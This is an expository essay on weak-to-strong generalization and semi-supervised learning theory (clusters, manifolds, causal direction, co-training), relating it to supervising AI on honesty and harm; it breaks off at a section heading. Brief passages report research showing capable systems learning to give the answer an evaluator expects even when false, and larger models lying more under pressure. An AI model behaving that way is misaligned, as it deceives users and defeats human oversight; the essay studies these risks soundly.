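# When unlabeled data lets a learner surpass its supervisor, and whether values meet those conditions

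## How a learner can end up more accurate than its labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a learner becomes more accurate than the supervisor that labelled its training examples. The supervisor can be a person, a hand-written rule or a smaller model. Some of its labels are wrong, and the learner never sees better ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a model at the level of GPT-2 to label examples for the much larger GPT-4, and GPT-4 became more accurate than its supervisor. Much of the relevant theory is older and comes from work on unlabeled data, meaning inputs whose true labels nobody has supplied. It gives conditions under which the learner does not pick up its supervisor's mistakes. Whether those conditions hold when the labels concern honesty or harm, rather than the content of a photograph,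 is an open question.

### The learning problem

Suppose a company wants to filter its email. Each email is an input, written *x*, and has a true label *y*, spam or not spam. In the standard framework, which Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, set out for their survey of the field, pairs of inputs and labels come from an unknown probability distribution *P*. The learner picks a rule *h* from a hypothesis class *H*, the set of rules it is able to end up with. For a simple learner, *H* might contain only rules that add up scores for individual words; for a large neural network it contains a great deal more. A loss function sets a penalty for each prediction, and the risk of a rule is its average penalty over the whole distribution:

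$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\,[\,\ell(h(X), Y)\,]$$

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate.

The distribution has two parts. *P(X)* describes how often each kind of email arrives, and *P(Y|X)* links emails to labels by giving the probability that a particular email is spam. Unlabeled data are samples from *P(X)* alone. A million unsorted emails will show which kinds are common and which resemble each other, but none is marked as spam or not spam.

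Knowing *P(X)* may or may not help a learner estimate *P(Y|X)*. Mey and Loog discuss work that ties this to whether the inputs cause the label or result from it. In medicine, for example, the causes of an illness, such as exposure to a toxin, can become more or less common without any change in how likely they are to make someone ill. An illness produces its symptoms, however, so their pattern in a population carries some information about who is ill. Even when *P(X)* doesn't help with *P(Y|X)*, unlabeled data can still be of some use, because the risk of a rule also depends on how common each input is.

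*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes a two-stage procedure. The supervisor first learns from *n* labelled examples. It then labels *m* new inputs, and the learner trains only on those inputs and the supervisor's predictions. The learner has surpassed the supervisor if its risk against the true labels is lower.

### Why copying looks inevitable

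In the second stage, the training loss counts the learner's disagreements with the supervisor, so the rule with the lowest loss is the supervisor's own, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues note that with infinite data, this kind of training should end in perfect imitation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider a system that earns reward whenever its answer matches an evaluator's best guess, and they call it robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible under every change in its circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the way those mistakes arise is learnable, then every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator, giving the answer the evaluator would give even when that answer is false.

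Learners sometimes become more accurate than their supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a model with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after training on the labels of a supervisor with 70% accuracy. The paper attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that the learner already had some things right that the supervisor had wrong.

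The argument for copying can also fail, because it assumes that the learner has enough weak labels to determine the supervisor's rule. Zeinalpour and Najafi drop that assumption in a linear model where supervisor and learner share a hypothesis class and training procedure. In this model, the learner becomes more accurate than the supervisor when the number of weak labels, *m*, falls in an intermediate range (in some cases, two separate ranges). With too few weak labels it learns too little of the signal, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise.

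A further premise is that the supervisor's rule lies in the learner's hypothesis class. If it does not, the learner has to leave out part of the rule, and that part may be error. As Li and Cai (2026) summarize it in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the learner inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. They construct two situations that differ only in whether the learner can represent the supervisors' largest error. The supervisors' average error is the same in both, but the learner's error is 6 when it can represent that largest error and 3 when it cannot.

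The learner can also leave out something the supervisor had right. Another of Li and Cai's examples amounts to three coins, *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor labels every toss with the number 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The learner can use only *u* and *z*, so it ends up with 2*u* + *z*. If the true value is ½*u* + *v*, the supervisor's average squared error is 3.25 and the learner's is 4.25, because the learner has dropped *v*, the one coin the supervisor had right. If the true value is instead −½*u* − *v*, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the learner's is 8.25. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained learner are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. A guarantee that the learner will improve therefore requires some assumption about how the true values relate to the inputs.

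### Fewer labels, or better ones

Unlabeled data can bring two benefits that are easy to confuse. The first is that a learner may need fewer correct labels to reach a given accuracy. This is the aim of semi-supervised learning, where the learner has a few correct labels and many unlabeled inputs. If the company's email falls into forty obvious groups, each all spam or all legitimate, then forty correct labels are enough, one for each group. Mey and Loog mention an extreme case in which the distribution of inputs completely determines the best rule. A learner that knows the distribution then makes no errors, while the error of a learner that doesn't know it falls only as one over the square root of the number of labels.

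The other benefit is correction. In this case the learner has plenty of labels, but many are wrong, and it must use the structure of the inputs to correct them. If 70 emails in a group are labeled "spam" and 30 are not, a learner that treats the group as one thing will call all 100 spam, overriding 30 of its supervisor's labels. A theorem showing that a learner needs fewer labels does not establish this benefit, because it assumes those few labels are correct. With only one label per group, the learner would apply a wrong label to the entire group.

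Neither benefit is guaranteed, because unlabeled data can lower accuracy when the assumption behind a method is false. Mey and Loog describe a result showing that, for one broad family of classifiers and under mild conditions, there is always some possible set of unseen labels that would make the semi-supervised learner perform worse than one that ignored the unlabeled data.

### Random slips and systematic errors

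Whether correct labels can outvote wrong ones depends on where the errors fall. For example, two clerks might label email for spam, each with 80% accuracy. The first hits the wrong key on a random fifth of emails. The second is careful but thinks that invoices are spam, and invoices make up a fifth of the mail. The first clerk's labels are mostly correct for every kind of email, so a learner that goes with the majority can end up close to 100% accurate. The second clerk labels every invoice as spam, and a learner that picks up this simple, consistent pattern stays at 80%.

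Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, compared random and systematic label errors on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image classifier with one wrong label for every correct one. When they drew each wrong label at random from the nine other classes, the classifier still reached 85.35% accuracy. When they always swapped a class for the same other class, accuracy fell to 40.72%. With one wrong label for every two correct ones, the gap was much smaller, with 89.19% accuracy for random errors and 87.99% for systematic ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since at that rate the true label is still the most common one for each class, whereas at one to one, systematic errors make it tie with the false label.

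Even these systematic errors are milder than the second clerk's, because chance still decided which photographs were mislabeled. The clerk mislabels every invoice. A low overall error rate doesn't help the learner with invoices, because all the correct labels are on other kinds of email. According to Burns and colleagues, the errors of small language models are more like the clerk's, in that they depend on the particular input and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

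### Measuring the gain

Burns and colleagues compare three accuracies: the supervisor's, the learner's after training on weak labels, and the ceiling, which is what the same learner reaches when it trains on true labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the possible gain that the learner achieves:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{learner} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

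With a supervisor at 60%, a learner at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A learner that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with true labels scores 1.

One experiment made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into every question. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

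Because PGR is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the learner's ceiling that the learner recovers, it can rank learners differently from accuracy. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor had 56.6% accuracy. One learner reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, so its PGR was 0.58. A stronger learner reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42. Calculating PGR also requires true labels, which are missing in the cases where people would most like to rely on a weak supervisor.

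### Representations, probes and directions

A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text before it is trained on weak labels, and this affects which rules it learns easily. For each input, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a vector that represents the input. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give the classic example, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The difference acts as a direction, a vector along which a concept (here gender) appears to vary.

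Researchers look for a direction by training a probe on the model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. For a linear probe, training aims to find weights **v** and an offset *b* such that **z**·**v** + *b* is above zero when the activations **z** come from an input that contains the concept and below zero when they come from one that does not. The weights **v** give the direction. The probe is itself a small learner, and its hypothesis class contains only flat cuts through the space of activations.

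A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which concept it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for white and black stones were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Other concepts span more than one direction. In some language models, for example, the representations of the days of the week form a circle.

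Cosine similarity compares two directions by the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found a similarity of 0.44 between an image model's directions for "sink" and "toilet". That is substantial, because two random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For the same reason, a similarity near 0 is weak evidence that a model separates two concepts in any special way.

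High probe accuracy can also be misleading. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a second set of probes whose positive examples were all false positives from the first set, so none contained the concept. Across 148 concepts, these probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes, and the two sets of directions had a mean similarity of 0.62. A probe for horses may therefore get much of its accuracy from detecting things that often appear with horses, such as fields and fences.

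### What the labels are about

The question matters for values because people may have to supervise systems whose conduct they cannot fully judge. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody can reliably check for safety or for whether it does what the user wanted. Human labels for such work would be weak and would probably contain systematic errors, since people tend to miss the same subtle flaws. Correct labels on easier cases do not solve the problem either. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge code from an engineer whose training labels are all correct. "Report whether the code works" and "report what the engineer would say" fit those labels equally well, because the two rules give different answers only on code whose faults the engineer cannot see.

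"Values" also covers several different things that a label might record, such as truth and honesty. Say someone sends an assistant a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The statement "it is safe" is true if the mushroom is in fact safe, whatever the assistant believes. For Friedl and colleagues, an honest answer is the one that is most probable given the speaker's own beliefs. An assistant that answers "safe" when its best guess is "poisonous" is therefore dishonest, even if the mushroom turns out to be edible.

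A language model can have more accurate beliefs than another and still be less honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked 27 models about facts under pressure to lie, and then again in neutral terms to establish what they believed. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

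Harmlessness is a property of a request or a response. Instructions for slipping the mushroom into a neighbour's dinner could be true and honestly given, and would still be harmful. Finally, a preference is a judgement between options. A rater reads two answers about the mushroom and picks one, perhaps because it is correct or perhaps because it is better written. Developers use such choices to train reward models, which predict which of two responses people would pick, and then train assistants to score well on those models. It is less clear what counts as a wrong label here, because two raters can differ over tone without either being mistaken. When Burns and colleagues calculated PGR for reward models, they used human preferences as the true labels. A PGR of 1 on that task would mean predicting those preferences as well as a model trained on them directly, including any choices the raters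 made because they overlooked something.

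## Points in clusters and on curves: the cluster and manifold assumptions

In the earlier group of 100 emails, 70 labels outvoted the other 30. That vote improves accuracy only if the whole group has one true label. This is the cluster assumption: inputs in the same dense group mostly share a label, so the boundaries between classes run through regions where inputs are sparse. It is the simplest condition under which a learner can use unlabeled data to correct its supervisor's errors.

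### One error rate, opposite results

Suppose the company's email falls into ten clusters of equal size, and all the emails in a cluster have the same true label. The supervisor labels 100 emails from each cluster and gets 30% of the 1,000 labels wrong. The learner can identify the clusters and gives each one the label that most of its 100 labeled emails received.

If every label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the learner mislabels a cluster only when at least 50 of its 100 labels are wrong, where one would expect about 30. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

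$$\exp(-2 \times 100 \times 0.2^2) = \exp(-8) \approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,000. (The exact probability is lower still, about 1 in 45,000.) The chance that the learner gets all ten clusters right is above 99.6%, although 30% of its training labels were wrong.

Now suppose the supervisor labels seven clusters perfectly and mislabels every email in the other three. Its error rate is still 30%. But in those three clusters the vote is 100 to 0 for the wrong label, so the learner's error rate stays at 30% however many labels it collects.

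Voting can also make the learner less accurate than its supervisor. If the supervisor is wrong on 60% of the emails in five clusters and on none in the other five, its error rate is again 30%. The learner gets every email in those five clusters wrong, so its error rate is 50%.

The vote works even if the errors are not random, as long as they are a minority in each cluster. For example, the clerk thinks that invoices are spam. If invoices make up less than half of a larger cluster of ordinary business correspondence, the correct labels on the other letters outvote the wrong labels on the invoices. If invoices form their own cluster, every label in it is wrong. The learner also has to treat the cluster as a unit, because a learner flexible enough to tell invoices from other business letters can reproduce the clerk's rule exactly.

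### Finding the clusters

The learner in this example already knew its clusters, whereas a real one has to find them in unlabeled data. Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, analysed a case in which it can. As Niyogi (2013), in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, explains their setting, the inputs come from two distributions *f* and *g*, one for each class, in proportions μ and 1 − μ:

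$$q(x) = \mu f(x) + (1-\mu)\, g(x)$$

The key assumption is that the mixture *q* is identifiable, meaning that it can be split into two such components in only one way. A learner with enough unlabeled email can then work out both components, and it needs labels only to tell whether *f* is the spam and *g* the legitimate mail, or the reverse. As labels are added, its error approaches the lowest possible error exponentially fast. Each extra batch of a fixed size cuts the gap by roughly the same factor, whereas at the ordinary rate of one over the square root of the number of labels, halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

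A learner with only two candidate rules is also hard to mislead. If it picks the rule that agrees with more of the weak labels, it will choose correctly as long as the supervisor agrees with the right rule on more than half of the emails. It cannot learn the clerk's mistake about invoices, because neither rule makes that mistake.

*Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) dropped the requirement that the inputs split into two distributions in a unique way and defined clusters by density alone. For a given level λ, the clusters are the connected regions where the density of inputs is above λ. Its cluster assumption is that the more probable label is the same everywhere in a cluster. Lowering λ makes this more demanding, since clusters can merge and each merged cluster must still have a single majority label.

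If the learner knows the islands and takes a majority vote on each, its excess risk there (its error rate minus the lowest achievable one) is at most

$$2\sum_j \delta_j\, e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}, \qquad \delta_j = \int_{T_j} |2\eta(x) - 1|\, p(x)\,dx$$

Here *n* is the total number of labels, *p* is the density of inputs, *T<sub>j</sub>* is island *j* and η(*x*) is the probability that the label at *x* is "spam". So δ<sub>*j*</sub> grows with the size of an island and with how lopsided its labels are. In the ten-cluster example it is only 0.04, because each cluster holds a tenth of the email, so with 1,000 labels the exponent is 0.8. The direct count for a single cluster gave an exponent of 8, so Rigollet's general bound is much looser.

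The bound is of little use when the labels on an island are close to evenly split, so Rigollet assumes that each δ<sub>*j*</sub> is either zero or larger than some fixed amount. In a single cluster with random errors on 30% of emails, 100 labels are enough for the guarantee of exp(−8), but with errors on 49%, it takes 40,000.

When the labels come from a weak supervisor, η describes the supervisor's labels, not the true ones. The theorem then guarantees that the learner will find the supervisor's majority label in each cluster. It is a further assumption that this label is correct. In the example with three mislabelled clusters, the supervisor gives every point in each of those clusters the same wrong label, so the learner converges on the wrong answer as fast as the theorem allows.

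Rigollet's result has two other limits. In the sparse regions between islands, the learner can learn only from its labels, and its error falls at the usual slow rate. The learner must also estimate the islands from unlabeled data, and Mey and Loog point out that the error from this estimation falls only polynomially with the amount of unlabeled data. Keeping the exponential rate therefore requires exponentially more unlabeled inputs than labels.

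### How wide the gap must be

Two clusters are no use to a learner that cannot see the gap between them. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out how wide the gap has to be. Their learner joins two inputs if it can get from one to the other by short hops between unlabeled points, with the estimated density staying roughly constant along the way. For *m* unlabeled points in a space of *d* dimensions, the method finds the right groups with high probability if the gap γ satisfies

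$$|\gamma| > C\left(\frac{m}{(\log m)^2}\right)^{-1/d}$$

where *C* is a constant. Apart from the logarithm, the right-hand side is proportional to the average spacing between unlabeled points, *m*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. The absolute value is there because clusters may also overlap, in which case γ is negative. The density jumps at the edges of the overlap, and the learner can detect the overlap as a region of its own.

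The exponent makes the condition much harder to meet as the number of dimensions grows. In a space one unit wide in every direction, a million points have an average spacing of about 0.001 in two dimensions, 0.25 in ten and 0.87 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, a learner with a million unlabeled points can therefore detect a gap only if it is almost as wide as the space.

Singh and colleagues show that for separate clusters, unlabeled data helps when the gap between them is wide compared with the spacing of the unlabeled points but narrow compared with that of the labeled ones. If the gap is wider, the labeled points are dense enough to reveal it, and a supervised learner finds it without help. When unlabeled data does help, the difference can be very large. For two clusters with opposite majority labels, the error of a learner that can identify both clusters falls exponentially with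 the number of labels *n*, while that of a supervised learner may fall only as *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> in *d* dimensions. At that rate, a supervised learner in ten dimensions would need about a thousand times as many labels to halve its error.

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, object that this comparison uses a different set of problems for each sample size, since the gap has to shrink as the data grow to stay within the useful range. They argue for using a fixed set of problems, and construct one on which a finite supply of unlabeled data improves the learning rate from one over the square root of the number of labels to exponential. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on changing the problems with the sample size, although they constructed their example to show it.

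These results concern how many labels a learner needs. When a weak supervisor labels every input, labels are plentiful, but the learner still has to detect the gap between clusters to determine which labels to pool. Otherwise it would pool labels from a spam cluster with those from a neighbouring cluster of legitimate mail.

A better representation may help. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (Epstein and Meir, 2019) studies networks that compress each input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. If reconstruction works well, the network cannot have mapped many distant inputs to nearly the same point, so clusters that were far apart stay reasonably far apart in fewer dimensions. By the rough figures above, going from a hundred dimensions to ten reduces the spacing of a million points from 0.87 to 0.25. The compression therefore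 helps if the gap between clusters shrinks by less than a factor of about 3.5.

### Separable does not mean clustered

Two classes can be easy to tell apart without forming clusters. Suppose points are spread evenly over a square, with spam in the left half and legitimate messages in the right half. A straight line separates the classes perfectly, but the density is the same on the line as everywhere else, so a learner couldn't find the line from any amount of unlabeled data alone.

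*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008), a paper mainly about worst-case limits, gives a less artificial case. Two equally common classes each follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2. The best boundary is at 1, halfway between the centres, and it classifies 84% of points correctly. The two curves add up to a single hump that peaks at this boundary instead of dipping there. The density is 0.242 at the boundary and 0.226 at the centre of either class.

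Many semi-supervised methods place the boundary where the data is sparsest. Here the correct boundary is the last one such a method would choose. It would instead put the boundary far out in one of the tails, so the learner would give nearly every point the same label and be right only about half the time. Even when the density dips between two unequal curves, the lowest point may not be the best boundary. In another of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, one bell curve is wider than the other, and placing the boundary at the lowest point between them raises the error by about a quarter. In a third example, with densities that fall off in straight lines, it doubles the error.

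Unlabeled data can still help with the single hump if the learner knows the shape of its components. Teicher, in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that any mixture of finitely many Gaussians can be split into Gaussian components in only one way. A learner that knows the hump consists of two Gaussians can therefore find their centres, place the boundary at 1 and use a few labels to determine which class is on each side, as in Castelli and Cover's setting. But if the real components are not Gaussian, the learner may split the hump in the wrong place.

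A probe that tells honest from dishonest answers with 84% accuracy shows that the two are largely separable along some direction, but not that there is a gap between them. Without a gap or some other known structure, unlabeled data gives a learner no basis for correcting a supervisor that puts the boundary in the wrong place.

### Curves and the manifold assumption

Unlabeled inputs can form clusters, but they can also lie along a curve. For example, when a camera photographs a patterned teapot on a turntable, each photograph may consist of a million pixel values, but only the teapot's angle changes from one to the next. The photographs therefore lie along a closed curve in the space of all possible images. This curve is a one-dimensional example of a manifold, a smooth surface of any dimension that lies within a larger space.

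Mey and Loog warn that "the manifold assumption" has two meanings. In the weaker sense, the inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, which implies nothing about their labels. In the stronger sense, which comes from *Manifold Regularization* (Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, 2006), inputs that are close together along the manifold also have similar label probabilities. This stronger version is nearly the cluster assumption, with distance along the manifold determining which inputs belong together.

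Niyogi uses a circle to show how much the shape can matter. Suppose the label is whether the teapot's spout points to the left or the right of the camera. One label then covers exactly half the circle and the other label the other half. A learner that knows the curve only has to find where the left-pointing half begins, which is a single number. Niyogi proves that its error is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{3\log n}{n}}$$

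after *n* correct labels, so it goes to zero. A learner that doesn't know the curve has no such guarantee. However many labels it receives, there is some way of bending the circle through space that keeps its expected error above a fixed constant.

Niyogi's proof constructs these curves by placing 2*n* short segments in a row, where *n* is the number of labeled points, and joining each segment by thin links to either the upper or the lower half of a large loop. The half that a segment joins determines its label. The segments look the same whichever way the links run, and the *n* labeled points can fall on at most half of them. If no labeled point lies on a link, the learner can only guess the labels of the remaining segments. Unlabeled points along the links would show which half each segment joins, and therefore its label.

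In practice, a learner can approximate the curve by linking each unlabeled input to its near neighbours. It then finds the patterns that vary most slowly across this network and fits the labels using only those. Niyogi proves that with unlimited unlabeled data this method recovers the fast rate for the circle. Göpfert and colleagues show that the contrast between impossible and easy learning no longer holds when unlabeled data are finite. If the curves can twist arbitrarily, any fixed number of points will miss crucial links on some of them.

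*Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression* (Lafferty and Wasserman, 2007) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It considers learners that predict a number, such as a price, from *D* input measurements. If the number varies smoothly with the inputs, the best achievable squared error generally falls with the number of labels *n* as *n*<sup>−4/(4+*D*)</sup>, which is extremely slow when *D* is large. If the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension *d*, the rate improves to *n*<sup>−4/(4+*d*)</sup>. With 10,000 labels, and ignoring constants, the error is about 0.7 for *D* = 100 and 0.01 for *d* = 4. But knowing the manifold does not by itself make the rate any faster, because an ordinary supervised method that predicts from nearby labelled points achieves the better rate without that knowledge. The labelled points all lie on the manifold, so a method that uses only close neighbours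 benefits from its low dimension automatically.

The two results differ in how tightly the manifold may fold. In Lafferty and Wasserman's setting, points that are close in space have similar values once there are enough of them. However many labelled points there are, Niyogi's family of curves contains one that folds back on itself too tightly for those points to resolve. He also shows that if the folding is limited, the supervised learner eventually catches up, although it may need an enormous number of labels.

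Lafferty and Wasserman do find a faster rate when they assume an explicit link between the inputs and the quantity to predict. In their simplest case, the density of inputs curves in the same way as the function being learned, and knowing the density improves the rate from *n*<sup>−4/(4+*D*)</sup> to *n*<sup>−8/(8+*D*)</sup>. This assumption is very strong, and they also discuss weaker versions.

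As with clusters, whether a learner can use a manifold to correct its supervisor's errors depends on where those errors fall. Suppose the photographs are spread evenly around the teapot's circle, and the learner must choose one half-circle to label as left-pointing. One supervisor is confused by a reflection and mislabels a stretch of 40 degrees in the middle of the left-pointing half. No half-circle can reproduce this mistake, and the one that best fits the labels is the true one, so the learner makes no errors. Another supervisor stands slightly to one side and switches labels 20 degrees too late at both ends of the half. It also mislabels 40 degrees, or 11% of the photographs, but its labels still form a half-circle, so the learner copies them exactly. Both supervisors err systematically and equally often, so counting wrong labels would not distinguish them.

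A learner can test such assumptions before relying on them, provided it has some correct labels to test against. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (Azizyan and colleagues, 2012) proposes a measure of distance in which paths through dense regions count as shorter, by an amount set by a parameter α. When α is zero, the distance is the ordinary one and the learner ignores the unlabeled data. The learner tries several values of α, checks each against labels it has held back, and keeps the best. According to Mey and Loog, choosing α this way adds only an error of the order of log(*n*)/*n*. But if the held-back labels come from a supervisor that mislabels three whole clusters, the clusters will predict those labels perfectly, and the assumption will appear to hold.

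### Whether the label causes the input

All of these methods need the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, to carry some information about how inputs relate to labels, *P(Y|X)*. Mey and Loog present Seeger's argument about the case where it carries none. Suppose one parameter, μ, governs which emails arrive, another, θ, governs which of them are spam, and knowing μ would not help predict θ. Unlabeled emails provide evidence only about μ, so a learner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability will have the same beliefs about θ after a million unlabeled emails as before.

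Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, connect this to causation. Their premise is that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect are independent, in the sense that neither contains information about the other. If the input causes the label, *P(X)* and *P(Y|X)* are exactly these two independent parts, and Seeger's argument applies. If the label causes the input, the independent parts are *P(Y)* and *P(X|Y)*, and the distribution of inputs combines them:

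$$P(X) = \sum_y P(Y=y)\,P(X \mid Y=y)$$

This has the same form as Castelli and Cover's mixture, with one component per class. The way spammers write affects both what email looks like overall and which emails are likely to be spam, so unlabeled email can help.

*Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2015) studies the asymmetry without noise. As a simple illustration, suppose the cause is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the effect is a strictly increasing function of it. Values of the effect bunch together where the function is flatter and thin out where it is steeper. A learner can work out the cause from these values alone, because an effect larger than 30% of all the effects must come from a cause of 0.3. The causes, however, would be evenly spread whatever the function was.

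Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction on existing data sets with a semi-supervised regression method. In seven of them, they judged that the quantity to predict caused at least some of the inputs. Unlabeled data reduced the error in all seven (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can return for seven data sets). In nine others, they judged that the inputs were the causes, and the method usually made little difference (p = 0.6523). The samples are small and the researchers assigned the causal directions themselves, so this is only supporting evidence. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports the same pattern for language, from a decipherment experiment and an analysis of published results.

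A learner's inputs often include both causes and effects of what it is predicting, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from risk factors and symptoms. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) argues that the useful information then lies in how the effects are distributed given the causes. The learner should look for clusters of symptoms among patients with similar risk factors, because a cluster in the whole population might only separate smokers from non-smokers.

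A label about values could describe a cause of the text or an effect of it. Someone who means to deceive chooses words for that purpose, so dishonesty is one of the causes of the text, and dishonest texts may well share features that unlabeled data would reveal. When a rater marks a request as harmful because of what it contains, the input causes the label. How often people send each kind of request then need not reveal which ones raters would mark as harmful, or whether raters would agree. The direction can also depend on how the question is worded, since "Did the sender intend harm?" is about a cause of the text and "Would an answer be harmful?" is about a consequence.

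Even if the inputs cause the label, unlabeled data can reduce a learner's overall risk by showing how common each input is. In one of two methods that Mey and Loog describe, Sokolovska and colleagues weight each labelled example by how common such inputs are in the full distribution compared with the labelled data. If newsletters make up 30% of the labelled email but only 10% of all email, each labelled newsletter counts a third as much as it would without weighting. In the long run, this weighting helps only when the hypothesis class does not contain the true relationship. For example, the best straight line through a curved set of points depends on where most of the points are.

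Kääriäinen's method considers all the rules that fit the labels, uses unlabeled data to measure how often they disagree, and picks the most central one. If the rules differ from each other on up to 20% of emails, an arbitrary choice could be wrong on 20%, while a central rule might be wrong on at most 10%. The method can at most halve the error bound. Both this method and reweighting assume the labels are correct. Reweighting a weak supervisor's labels gives a better estimate of how the supervisor would label typical email, and if some of the labels are wrong, the true rule may not be among the rules that fit them.

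## Web pages with two descriptions: co-training and compatibility

With clusters and curves, a learner corrects a label by comparing an input with its neighbours. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) instead uses a second description of the same input. Its example is a program that identifies the home pages of university courses. A reader could recognise such a page from its own text or from the text of links to it on other pages. Blum and Mitchell call each description a view, and they assume that either view would be enough to classify every page, given plenty of labels. In co-training, a rule based on one view acts as a weak supervisor by labelling pages for a learner that uses the other view.

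### Why errors in one view look random in the other

A rule that uses only link text might mislabel 30% of 1,000 course pages and 30% of 1,000 other pages. It would then label 700 of the course pages and 300 of the other pages "course". A learner trains on these 2,000 labels but uses only the words on the pages.

Blum and Mitchell's key assumption is conditional independence, which means that among pages of the same class, the link text carries no information about the page text. Suppose 200 of the course pages mention a final exam. The link rule is wrong on about 30% of them, just as it is on course pages in general, and labels about 140 correctly. The same goes for any other group of course pages that the learner can pick out by their words. Even if the link rule's errors are systematic, for example because it misses every page whose links give only a course number, they are indistinguishable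 from random ones to a learner that is given only the page text.

This changes which rule has the lowest training loss. Suppose the learner considers a rule on page text that misclassifies a share *e* of the pages. It disagrees with a weak label whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. Within each class their errors are independent, so the rate of disagreement is

$$0.3(1-e) + 0.7e = 0.3 + 0.4e$$

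A rule with 10% error disagrees with 34% of the labels, and the true rule disagrees with 30%. No rule based on page text can disagree with fewer than 30%, so with enough labels the learner learns the true rule. It cannot copy its supervisor, because the supervisor's mistakes depend on information the learner doesn't have.

Now suppose the errors depend on the page text. The link rule misses all 300 course pages that contain the word "seminar", because people link to them by the speaker's name, and it wrongly accepts the 300 non-course pages that contain "workshop". Its error rate is still 30% in each group. But a rule on page text can now reproduce every weak label by rejecting pages with "seminar" and accepting pages with "workshop". The true rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, so the learner copies the supervisor instead and gains nothing.

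Partial dependence does not always do harm. If the link rule missed 45% of the seminar pages and 24% of the other course pages, it would still miss about 30% overall, and most labels would be correct for both kinds of page. A flexible learner with enough data would classify both kinds correctly.

### How weak the first rule can be

The link rule can be much worse than this. Blum and Mitchell require only that it marks a non-negligible share of pages as "course", and that a marked page is noticeably more likely than average to be a course page. Suppose 22% of all pages are course pages, and the rule marks 10% of pages, 60% of those correctly. It then misses 73% of the course pages and wrongly marks 5% of the others.

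A majority vote among the course pages would fail, because most of their labels are wrong. The labels are still informative, since 27% of course pages are labeled "course" and only 5% of other pages are. Blum and Mitchell prove that a learner that can handle ordinary random label noise can also succeed here if α + β is less than 1, where α is the share of course pages with a wrong label and β is the share of other pages with one. The learner adds noise to even out the two error rates. In this example, it changes each "not course" label to "course" with a probability of about 40%. Labels in both classes are then wrong about 43% of the time, so the majority label is right in each class.

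To complete the proof, let *c* be the share of pages that the rule marks, *p* the share of all pages that are course pages, and *q* the share of marked pages that are. Under conditional independence, the two error rates are the same for every kind of page text, and

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - c\,\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

This is below 1 whenever *q* is larger than *p*, that is, whenever the rule is better than a guess. Once it has such a rule, the learner needs only unlabeled pages.

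### The experiment with course pages

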